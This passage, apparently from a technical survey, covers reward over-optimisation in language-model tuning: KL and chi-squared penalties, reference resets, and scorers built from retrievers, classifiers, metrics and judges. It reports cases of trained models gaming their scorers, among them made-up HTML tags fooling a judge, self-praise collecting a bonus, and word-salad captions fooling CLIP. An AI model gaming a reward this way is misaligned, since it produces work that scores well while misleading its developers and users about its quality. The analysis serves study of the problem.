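The true reward barely changes in the heavy-tailed case. If true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' ceiling limits the gain in true reward to 0.2 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and that limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because an enormous proxy score comes with essentially no improvement over the reference policy. It would also be hard to spot, because someone who read 100 outputs from the policy in the example would see no altered ones about nine times in ten.

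The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. An output with a probability of one in a trillion will not turn up in a batch, so policy gradient would have to reach it through less extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence would both grow large, in which case the true reward might still improve.

They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This happens because the tilted policy's factor exp(λ(V + X)), where V is the true reward and X is the error, splits into exp(λV) · exp(λX). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy improves the true reward just as if the scorer had made no errors.

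Independence is a strong condition, and weaker ones that sound sufficient are not. In a counterexample from the paper, true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1 have errors with variance 4, and all other outputs have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, and their tails are light. Yet nearly all the very highest scores belong to middling outputs with lucky errors, so selecting ever higher scores can't take the average true reward beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but even among the middling outputs a better one reaches a high score more easily, which takes the limit to 1.)

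To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence for Starling was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token strings with the highest possible scores. Llama's log-probability for the best one was about −1,340, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in score.

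This suggests that reward models of this type don't have the catastrophic flaw, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and measured scores, not errors. A scorer with a fixed maximum, such as the council's search engine, can't have it. But light tails don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw a clear decline. Kwa and colleagues tentatively explain this by errors that depend on the true reward, so the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

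### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL is cheap in the heavy-tailed example because it charges for the logarithm of p/q. Making an output a billion times more likely costs only 20.7 per unit of probability moved. The *chi-squared divergence* charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(p ‖ q) = (average of p(y)/q(y) under p) − 1

The policy that cost 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 0.001 × 10⁹, or one million.

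When the policy moves from q to p, the average of any quantity f changes by the sum over outputs y of q(y) · ( p(y)/q(y) − 1 ) · ( f(y) − f̄ ), where f̄ is the average under q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of f under q. If f is the scorer's error, a small chi-squared divergence therefore keeps the change in average error small, however the errors are distributed, provided their variance under q is finite. Errors whose tail probability falls as t⁻³ meet this condition, even though that tail is heavy enough to defeat a KL penalty, while a t⁻² tail just fails it.

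Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Measure the gains in proxy score and true reward in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy, and call them A and B. Let c be the correlation between the two, also under the reference policy. The proxy score is then c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The average of that remainder can rise by at most √χ², which gives

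B ≥ ( A − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ) / c

In the three-answer example, this guarantees a true reward of at least 0.82 at λ = 20, where the actual value is 0.857. This is useful to a developer because everything on the right-hand side except A and χ² comes from the reference policy's outputs, which people can rate before tuning begins. But a modest sample may contain none of the rare outputs with very large errors, and the measured correlation will then be too high.

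In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and a language model tuned with a reward model, chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive than KL penalties to how strong the penalty was set, and often reached a higher true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. If a language model writes one answer and stops, and the whole answer is treated as a single action, the two comparisons are the same.

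*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. DPO expresses an answer's implied score through log(p/q). The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of the loss so that it in effect uses p/q + log(p/q), the form implied by a combined chi-squared and KL penalty. Making an answer a thousand times more likely then requires a score difference of about 1,000β instead of 6.9β, so a small error in the score can no longer make a rare answer vastly more likely.

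Huang and colleagues guarantee that χPO will do nearly as well as a target policy, given enough comparisons. The number needed grows with the average of p/q under that target, which is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence. For methods without such caution, including DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. χPO should therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, and should never end up much worse than the reference policy. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the log-odds rule used to train reward models. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can offer the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

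There is still little evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as primarily theoretical. Long outputs are also a practical problem. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole output is about 17,000, although the change may be only a harmless change in style. Neither divergence helps much when the scorer overrates something common. With Wahi's second faulty scorer, moving all the probability onto the worthless output, which starts at 50%, gives a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats and a chi-squared divergence of only 1.

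### Dropping or resetting the reference policy

Some developers have removed the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, left it out when training on tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Developers usually remove it to let the policy move further from its starting point. The Kimi team kept the penalty to stabilise training.

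Whether dropping the KL penalty is safe depends on the scorer. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One group of runs used a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and also rewarded the required format. The other used a small language model that was given the correct answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems. The last row shows gradient regularisation, the researchers' alternative to the penalty.

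| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program as scorer, the smaller model did about 8 points worse with the KL penalty, and the larger model did almost the same with or without it. With the judge as scorer, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Models trained without the penalty had learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. A training recipe without the penalty can therefore work well with an answer-checking program but fail badly when a developer replaces that program with a judge model.

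Shah and colleagues also found that weaker penalties gave higher accuracy when a program checked the answers, but that the penalty could still help stabilise training. Large training runs often generate outputs with a slightly outdated copy of the policy to save time, and in their tests a correctly placed KL penalty stabilised runs of this kind that were otherwise unstable.

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Liu and colleagues proposed these *reference resets* in 2025 because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference and can come to dominate the score. In theory, enough resets remove almost all of the penalty's protection. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each output y by another factor of exp( r(y)/β ), so i rounds produce the same policy as a single round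 with a penalty coefficient of β/i.

In practice the results have been better than this suggests. Ackermann and colleagues tuned four models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. Resetting the reference policy at fixed intervals raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β they tried for that model did as well. Two of the other three models also improved, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest model and worse for the two larger ones.

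The researchers attribute this to the gradient shrinking late in each round, as the policy settles where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the proxy score. The proxy also agreed better with the gold scorer there. Gradient regularisation aims for such flat regions directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, and it needs no reference policy. It beat the KL penalty in every comparison in the GSM8K table and at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm. However, the theory behind it assumes continuous actions, and text is discrete. A scorer that overrates a broad class of outputs could also produce a flat region where the score is too high.

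## When the scorer is a retriever or a ranker

The council's search engine was invented, but researchers have tuned language models against real search programs in much the same way. A high score from a search program means only that a text picks out the right item from a collection, whereas a reward model is built to predict which of two texts people prefer. How close the search program's score comes to the true reward depends largely on who reads the text afterwards.

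### From embeddings to a reward

A *retriever* finds the items in a collection that best match a piece of text, called the query, and a *ranker* puts them in order. Most modern retrievers use *embeddings*, which are lists of several hundred numbers. A neural network produces one for each text or image and is trained to give related items similar lists. To score an item against the query, the program takes the *dot product* of their lists, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a query at (2, 1) scores 3 with a document at (1, 1), 2 with one at (1, 0) and 1 with one at (0, 1), so the program returns them in that order. Older *lexical* retrievers, such as BM25, score a document by the words it shares with the query and give rare words more weight.

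*Precision at 1* is the share of queries for which the right item ranks first. *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives partial credit for relevant items ranked lower. Each relevant item at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, and irrelevant items add nothing. Dividing this total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. nDCG@5 counts only the first five results. If only one item is relevant, nDCG@5 is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.39 when it ranks fifth and 0 when it ranks below fifth.

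Either measure can serve as the proxy score, but both stay the same until a change in wording moves one item past another. A smoother reward turns the match scores into probabilities and takes the logarithm of the right item's share. For a caption c and its picture i, this is

reward = match(c, i) − log Σ exp( match(c, j) )

where the sum runs over all the candidate pictures j, including i. Suppose a caption scores 2 with its own picture and 1 with each of two others. The right picture's probability is 0.58 and the reward is −0.55. A more specific caption that scores 2 with its own picture and 0 with the others raises the probability to 0.79 and the reward to −0.24. But a stock phrase that adds 0.5 to all three scores leaves the reward at −0.55, because the increase cancels. The other candidates, called *distractors*, therefore protect against one simple kind of exploitation.

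### A captioner that helps a retriever find the picture

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, used this reward to tune ClipCap, a captioning model that feeds an image into the language model GPT-2. The frozen scorer was CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. ClipCap wrote a caption for each picture, and CLIP scored the caption against that picture and 99 others chosen at random.

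The researchers used plain policy gradient with no KL penalty, and subtracted a running average of past rewards from each reward. The reward was a log probability, which is never above zero, so without the subtraction, training makes every caption the model tries less likely, even a good one. Retrieval accuracy on a validation set reached only 34.3% without it. Tuning needed pictures but no human captions.

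They tuned two versions of ClipCap, one already trained on COCO and the other on Conceptual Captions. COCO is a set of photographs with captions that people wrote for the purpose, while Conceptual Captions pairs web pictures with their *alt text*, the description a web page attaches to an image. The table gives precision at 1 among 100 pictures and CIDEr, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same picture, giving more weight to distinctive ones.

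| Dataset | Retrieval before tuning | Retrieval after tuning | Retrieval with human captions | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 74.2% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 108.6 | 105.4 |
| Conceptual Captions | 82.5% | 94.4% | 81.6% | 87.2 | 55.3 |

The result on Conceptual Captions looks like over-optimisation, since the proxy score rose while CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, fell by more than a third. But CIDEr is also a proxy, and the alt text it was computed against is a poor standard. Alt text often makes sense only on its original page, and the makers of the dataset replaced names with general terms such as "tourist attraction". One picture's alt text is "digital art selected for the #". The untuned captioner reproduced it exactly, while the tuned one wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

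To find out whether the lower similarity was a real loss, the researchers asked people to do the same matching task as the retriever. They grouped each of 500 pictures from Conceptual Captions with the nine pictures that CLIP rated most similar to it, leaving out near-duplicates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the ten pictures with one caption and clicked on the best match. The caption was either the original alt text or one written by the untuned or the tuned captioner. Each worker saw 100 sets with the caption types mixed, plus five easy sets to check attention. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got more than one easy set wrong.

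| Caption | People who chose the right picture |
|---|---|
| Untuned captioner | 36.2% |
| Original alt text | 42.8% |
| Tuned captioner | 47.6% |

Guessing would give 10%. With about 500 answers per type of caption, and assuming the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between any two of these figures is roughly 3 points. The tuned captioner's 11-point lead over the untuned one is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but its 5-point lead over the alt text could be. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the large fall in CIDEr did not make the captions less useful for identifying pictures.

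Better identification doesn't show that the captions were more accurate. In one case, the tuned captioner wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird but also mentioned its pink nose, which was enough for the worker to find the image. A blind reader who relied on that caption would get a false idea of the picture. Identification is closer to the true reward than CIDEr is, but it is still only part of that reward.

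Results on unfamiliar datasets also suggest that tuning mainly removed the habits of one captioning style. CIDEr rose for both versions on every one of these datasets. The version trained on Conceptual Captions improved from 37.0 to 53.2 on COCO, and from 36.6 to 54.0 on pictures of objects that don't appear in COCO. The COCO version gained less, for example from 41.7 to 44.8 on a set of Flickr photographs. The adjectives most typical of the alt text included "new", "other" and "musical", while those most typical of the tuned captions included "red", "green" and "blue".

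It is less clear how far the captions suit CLIP in particular. The researchers repeated the experiment with BLIP, a captioner that doesn't contain CLIP, and again found better retrieval and usually higher CIDEr on unfamiliar pictures, so the gains can't be explained by using CLIP in both the captioner and the scorer. But every automatic retrieval test used the same CLIP model that had supplied the reward as its retriever, so only the human test had an independent judge.

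In a side experiment, Dessì and colleagues made the training task harder by replacing ten of the random distractors with very similar pictures. Retrieval on COCO rose from 84.8% to 85.2%, but CIDEr dropped from 105.4 to 98.7. On Conceptual Captions, the same captioner got worse on both measures. They suspected that the harder task had led the captioner to overfit the "quirks of the frozen retriever", and suggested alternating between several retrievers during tuning. They published results only for the start and end of training, so readers can't tell whether the captions passed a turning point.

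### Similarity without distractors

A simpler reward measures only how well a caption matches its own picture. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried this on COCO in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. They first trained a captioner to imitate human captions, then tuned it to raise CLIP's similarity score. The retrieval figures below aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which came from sets of only 100 pictures.

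| Training | Right picture retrieved first | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.8% | 110.3 |
| Then CLIP similarity | 42.5% | 11.2 |
| Then CLIP similarity plus a grammar score | 35.8% | 71.0 |

This time the fall in CIDEr reflected worse captions. One description of parked aeroplanes ended with "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Yet these captions did far better on retrieval than the human ones, which reached 29.5%.

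CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, not to judge whether a sentence is well formed. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) cites work which found that CLIP treats a text much like a bag of words, so word order hardly matters. Adding a word that fits the picture can then raise the score even if it ruins the sentence.

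Distractors may explain why Dessì and colleagues saw no such breakdown, since a word that matches every picture equally well doesn't raise their reward. But they also used a different captioner and training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. When they used raw similarity as the reward in their own system, retrieval accuracy on a validation set was 85.2%, against 86.2% for the reward with distractors. They didn't report fluency for that trial. The two rewards may have produced very different captions, but a developer who looked only at retrieval accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

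To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues made damaged copies of human captions by repeating, removing, inserting or shuffling words. They trained an addition to CLIP's text network to tell the originals from the copies, and included its estimate that a caption was grammatical in the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and most of the repetition disappeared. Retrieval fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that some of the earlier gain had depended on the broken wording.

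Ten people then compared captions for 50 pictures. They preferred the repaired version's captions to those from a model tuned on CIDEr by 51% to 31%, and to those from the imitation-only model by 49% to 42%, with the rest ties. On how well the captions described relations between objects, the repaired version and the imitation-only model were nearly level, at 44.6% and 44.2%, although the paper describes a strong preference on every criterion. The judges did not see captions from the model tuned on similarity alone.

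Moratelli and colleagues retrained the scorer on actual exploits. They tuned one captioner against CLIP's similarity score and another against PAC-S, a version of CLIP retrained on cleaner captions, and collected the faulty captions from both. They then trained CLIP to match each picture with its human caption and not with the faulty ones, froze the result and tuned a new captioner against it.

| Scorer | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
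|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CLIP similarity | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Retrained on faulty captions | 81.4 | 2.6 |

When the researchers trained with artificially damaged captions instead of the collected ones, CIDEr reached only 41.2, so real exploits evidently worked better than invented ones, at least for this method. However, with the same image encoder, the retrained scorer and the grammar score of Cho and colleagues gave almost the same CIDEr (72.0 and 71.0), and the grammar score left slightly fewer repetitions. The retrained scorer also improved retrieval from 24.8% to 47.1%, but the retrieval test used CLIP, the model they had built the scorer from. They didn't ask people to judge the captions.

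### Language drift with a fixed listener

Researchers who train programs to communicate call this kind of decay *language drift*. The program that writes is the speaker, and the retriever is the listener. Freezing the listener prevents the two from developing a private code together, but the speaker can still drift towards whatever odd language the listener accepts.

*Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) trained a speaker with two frozen listeners. Both were copies of ALIGN, an image–text model, but one saw altered pictures, for example in black and white. The reward was the accuracy of the listener with normal pictures minus that of the other, so the speaker had to give clues that only the first could use. In the black-and-white case, it learned to mention almost nothing but colour. It described one COCO picture of a cyclist as "a red and white". By then both listeners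 were much less accurate than at the start, but the reward had gone up because it measured only the gap between them.

The speaker consisted of an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter between them. The researchers trained only the adapter, which has 1.6 million of the speaker's 1.7 billion parameters. They report that training more of the speaker caused more drift, but give no figures. A likely reason is that the adapter controls what the language model receives about the picture but can't change how that model puts words together, which limits the policies training can reach. Singh and colleagues suggest adding a KL penalty if drift remains a problem.

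The number of trainable parameters can't fully explain the drift. Dessì and colleagues tuned all of GPT-2 and noticed no repeated words or bad grammar, but their learning rate was 3,000 times smaller than the one Singh and colleagues used. A developer who has to tune a whole model may therefore be able to limit drift by using a lower learning rate.

Singh and colleagues also tested a reward without distractors, using the difference between the two listeners' raw match scores. In the black-and-white setting, the speaker began to name the same colour for every picture. This is more direct evidence that distractors help, because the rest of the experiment was largely the same. With blurred pictures, however, the reward without distractors worked better.

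They checked fluency by measuring the probability that an independent language model assigned to each word of the captions, assuming that drift would lower it. In one of five COCO runs, the speaker produced long, repetitive captions, and the language model gave their words higher probabilities than usual because repetition is easy to predict after the first few instances. A developer who relied on the measure could miss such repetition, which CLIP similarity tends to cause.

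### Rewriting the user's query

In text search, a language model can rewrite a query before it reaches the retriever. Nobody needs to read the rewritten query, so clumsy wording does no harm if it brings back the right documents. People have also labelled which documents are relevant in the standard test collections. This makes nDCG much closer to the true reward here than retrieval accuracy is for captions. (Search agents that earn a reward for a correct final answer are a different case, because their scorer checks the answer.)

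Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, ran into a different problem when they reproduced earlier methods. The reward was nDCG@10 from a retriever called BGE, which already did well on the users' own queries. Most rewrites lowered the score, so the models learned to copy the query. An earlier prompt had encouraged this by telling the model to leave a query alone if it couldn't improve it. The researchers changed the prompt to encourage rewriting, then also subtracted a small penalty for exact copies. (The paper gives the penalty as 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another.) On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, the results were:

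| Set-up | Queries changed | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new prompt accounted for nearly all of the increase in rewriting. The penalty produced a few more rewrites and a slightly lower score, perhaps because some queries could not be improved. The model can also avoid the penalty by changing a single character.

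A model that returns a user's query unchanged leaves the user no worse off than before, so this copying isn't over-optimisation, though Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking. It is closer to what Shang and colleagues described, where training can stall around mediocre outputs.

A more troubling explanation is that the scorer partly rewards queries for resembling the benchmark's own wording. The researchers point out that many retrievers have been trained on these same benchmarks and that even a sensible rewording can sharply lower their scores. If this explanation is right, a model tuned on the reward could learn a preference that doesn't help with other people's queries.

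The full method gives the model five written strategies to choose from, such as spelling out which person a name refers to or breaking up a complex question. Compared with the original queries, the best versions raised nDCG from 0.663 to 0.696 on HotpotQA and from 0.368 to 0.404 on a medical collection. These are useful gains for a model with 4 billion parameters, though GPT-4.1 scored 0.712 on HotpotQA with prompting alone. The researchers also measured the number of tokens the model wrote, which fell. They tested the tuned model only with BGE, and used a second retriever only to compare prompts for untuned models, so we don't know whether the gains from tuning would carry over to other retrievers.

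### Rewriting the documents

A search company can also rewrite its documents in advance to make them easier to retrieve for every later query. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues used GRPO to tune small Qwen models to do this. To score a rewrite, they put it in the index in place of the original document and measured the change in nDCG@5. The reward was the average change over queries for which the document was relevant, plus the average change over a set of queries for which it wasn't.

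Including irrelevant queries penalises stuffing a document with popular words, because such a document would rise in searches where it doesn't belong and push better results down. In a test on computer code, nDCG@5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 75.1 without tuning, 76.0 after tuning with relevant queries only, and 77.3 after tuning with both kinds.

The main experiments covered code and scanned pages with charts and tables. The table shows the average nDCG@5 over both.

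| Retriever | Original documents | Rewritten by the untuned model | Rewritten by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.7 | 35.5 | 39.1 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 58.4 | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen's small embedding model | 59.3 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

Much of the improvement came from having an untuned language model rewrite the documents, and tuning the model added another 3 to 4 points. The extra gain wasn't due to padding. On one collection of code, the tuned model's versions averaged 346 tokens, compared with 382 for the untuned model's and 183 for the original documents.

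The researchers also tested whether a rewriting model tuned for one retriever would help another. The next table gives the change in nDCG@5 from tuning, on the scanned pages only.

| Tuned for | Qwen small | Qwen large | OpenAI small | OpenAI large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen small | +4.8 | +1.4 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| OpenAI small | −1.0 | −0.3 | +4.3 | +1.5 |

About a third of the gain carried over to a larger retriever from the same company, and little or none to the other company's. Differences of around one point may be due to chance, but most of what the model learned from tuning was how to suit one particular retriever. A company can tolerate this if it can tune again whenever it changes its search engine. Testing with only the retriever that supplied the reward, as in the work on captions and queries, can therefore make a gain look more general than it is.

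The gains also depended on the training queries. When queries generated by a language model replaced the labelled ones, the benefit of tuning fell from 4.8 points to 0.3 for Qwen's small retriever and from 4.3 to 0.9 for OpenAI's. Perhaps the model had been learning how the people behind the benchmark phrase their questions.

Uzan and colleagues argue that their reward is the target itself, not a proxy. That is reasonable if the search engine uses the rewritten text only to find a document and then shows the user the original. It is wrong if people read the rewritten text, or if another program answers questions from it, because the text then also has to be true to the original. The main text of the paper reports no test of whether the rewrites are true to the originals. In its worked example, the model added comments to some code and changed "while b" to "while b != 0", which does the same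 thing for ordinary numbers. An edit that broke the code but ranked equally well would have earned the same reward.

### Writing to outrank competitors

Publishers have an incentive to write for the ranker, and their readers see the result. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a repeated game. Several language models start with the same document for a query and compete to rank as high as possible. In each round, every model revises its version, a ranker orders the versions, and the models receive the order but not the scores.

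The researchers tuned models of under 10 billion parameters for this game. In the simpler of two methods, a model writes a document for a query and several revisions of it, and the ranker orders them. DPO then trains the model on pairs made of the highest-ranked revision, as the preferred answer, and the lowest-ranked, as the rejected one. In the other method, the pairs come from simulated games, so the training data also reflects how competitors respond. Both methods use the ranker's ordering in place of the preferences that people would normally supply.

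Mordo and colleagues report that the tuned models consistently and substantially outperformed models that relied on prompts alone, and that they also did well with rankers they hadn't trained against. The study's rankers included BM25 and three that use embeddings.

Success with an unfamiliar ranker is encouraging because the models may have learned to write documents that answer the query better, but they may instead have found weaknesses that several rankers share. Success with a gold scorer is ambiguous in the same way.

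The game's design gives some reason for caution. All three human judges had rated every starting document highly relevant to the query, so there was limited room to make it more relevant. The preference pairs depend only on rank, so a revision with an invented fact becomes the preferred answer whenever it ranks first. One publisher can move up only if another moves down, so a model's success in the game doesn't by itself mean that readers get better documents.

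## When the scorer is a classifier, a text metric or a judge model

Classifiers, text metrics and judge models mostly score one output at a time, so if a stock phrase raises the score of one output, the policy gains by adding it to every output. In the captioning work, the distractors cancelled out gains of that kind. These scorers range from a few lines of code that count words to large language models that grade essays, and they differ a good deal in what the policy learns to exploit and how soon.

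### Classifiers

A classifier sorts texts into categories and usually gives a probability for each. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then tuned GPT-2 to continue book passages in a way the classifier would label positive. The reward was the classifier's log odds of "positive", which has no upper limit. Raising the probability from 50% to 99% adds 4.6 to the reward, and raising it from 99% to 99.99% adds another 4.6, though few readers would notice the second change.

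The researchers used a KL penalty because they expected incoherent text without one. Even with the penalty, people asked to pick the more positive continuation mostly preferred a policy tuned on human choices to the one tuned on the classifier. The classifier had learned how satisfied customers write, which differs from how novelists write cheerful passages.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that added a classifier to the scorer as a deliberate fault. The researchers tuned Qwen3-4B against a judge model that marked answers with a rubric. A second judge, acting as the classifier, checked only for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the score when it was present. The feature was a set of favoured words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format.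 The researchers recorded the two parts of the score separately so that they could track the rubric score without the bonus.

The eight runs covered all four features on medical questions and on instruction-following. In six of them, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The table gives benchmark scores for each task.

| Training | Medical questions | Instruction-following |
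|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With a bonus for favoured words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| With a bonus for blessings | 43.2 | Not exploited |
| With a bonus for a format | Not exploited | 27.3 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model worse on both tasks than it was before training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by another language model, the self-praising version from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the version trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also favours self-praise.

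Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start later when the feature seldom appeared in good answers. In the first 60 steps on instruction-following, the odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were about half those for an unsuccessful one, and exploitation began at step 478. Favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. A feature that accompanies good answers is reinforced along with them. However, six runs are too few to establish the relationship.

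### Translation metrics

Learned metrics such as BLEURT compare a translation with a human reference and predict the rating a person would give it. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues tuned translation models to score higher on several such metrics. They found that BLEURT and BARTScore have "universal translations", single outputs that score well for any source text. An ordinary test of a metric would not reveal this, because no working translation system gives the same output for every input.

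Selection can exploit a metric's errors even when the model isn't tuned. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a system generates many candidate translations, uses the metric to compare each one with all the others, and returns the one with the highest average score. For example, if the metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4, the averages are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C, so the system returns A. This usually removes odd translations, but it also favours whatever the metric overrates.

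In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag compared metric scores with human ratings for translations that a metric had chosen. That metric overestimated their quality, as one would expect, but so did other learned metrics. A second learned metric is therefore a weaker check than it seems, probably because such metrics are trained from similar models on similar ratings.

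### Matching a reference answer

When a question has a short factual answer, the scorer can compare strings. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained models to answer questions using a simulated search engine. In preliminary experiments they rewarded exact matches, and the policy produced very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. They give no figures. A strict exact match would score such an answer 0, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the correct string.

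They switched to an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. Long lists score poorly on this metric. If the correct answer is "Mill Lane", then "Mill Lane" scores 1, but a 20-word list that includes it scores 4/22, or 0.18.

A short list of candidate answers can still score higher on average than a single guess. Suppose the policy gives Mill Lane and Church Road a 50% chance each of being correct. Guessing one of them scores 0.5 on average, while "Mill Lane Church Road" is certain to score 0.67. The single guess is better only if the policy is more than two-thirds sure of it. F1 also ignores meaning, so "not Mill Lane" scores 0.8 when the correct answer is "Mill Lane". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), adds that any check on the final answer alone gives the same reward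 to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

### Counting the features of legal writing

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a scorer that does not measure correctness. It counts the citations, legal terms and words in an answer and expresses each count in standard deviations from the untuned model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. It then adds the three values with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to tune Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They limited answers to 256 tokens and prompted the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

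Over about 15,000 scored answers, the smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one) stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy score averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

The flat true reward hides a collapse, which shows up in a separate test on 320 questions:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
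|---|---|---|
| Right | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The untuned model was hardly better than guessing, so its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and its average score was almost the same as that of a model that outputs nothing.

The missing verdicts seem to be a result of answer length. The scorer rewarded extra words up to about 308, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. Answers grew until they reached that limit, which cut off the last line, where the verdict belonged. The policy may also have learned to avoid giving a verdict. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would settle the question. When the tuned model did give a verdict, it was right 66% of the time, but on only about 35 questions.

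They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under this scorer. The proof assumes that adding a verdict doesn't change the three counts. But under that assumption, a policy that ends the same text with a verdict gets the same score, so neither policy has an advantage. The loss of answers comes from the length limit.

Length was the damaging feature, but it contributed little to the rise in the proxy score. One standard deviation of length is about 67 words, so the 86 words that answers gained on average added only about 0.4 points. Citations and legal terms must account for most of the 2.2-point rise. A developer who ranked the three features by their contribution to the score would therefore have suspected citations or legal terms rather than length.

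### A rolling correlation as a warning sign

To see whether the proxy score still had anything to do with correctness, Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between the two over the latest 128 scored answers:

correlation = Cov(proxy score, true reward) / (SD of proxy score × SD of true reward)

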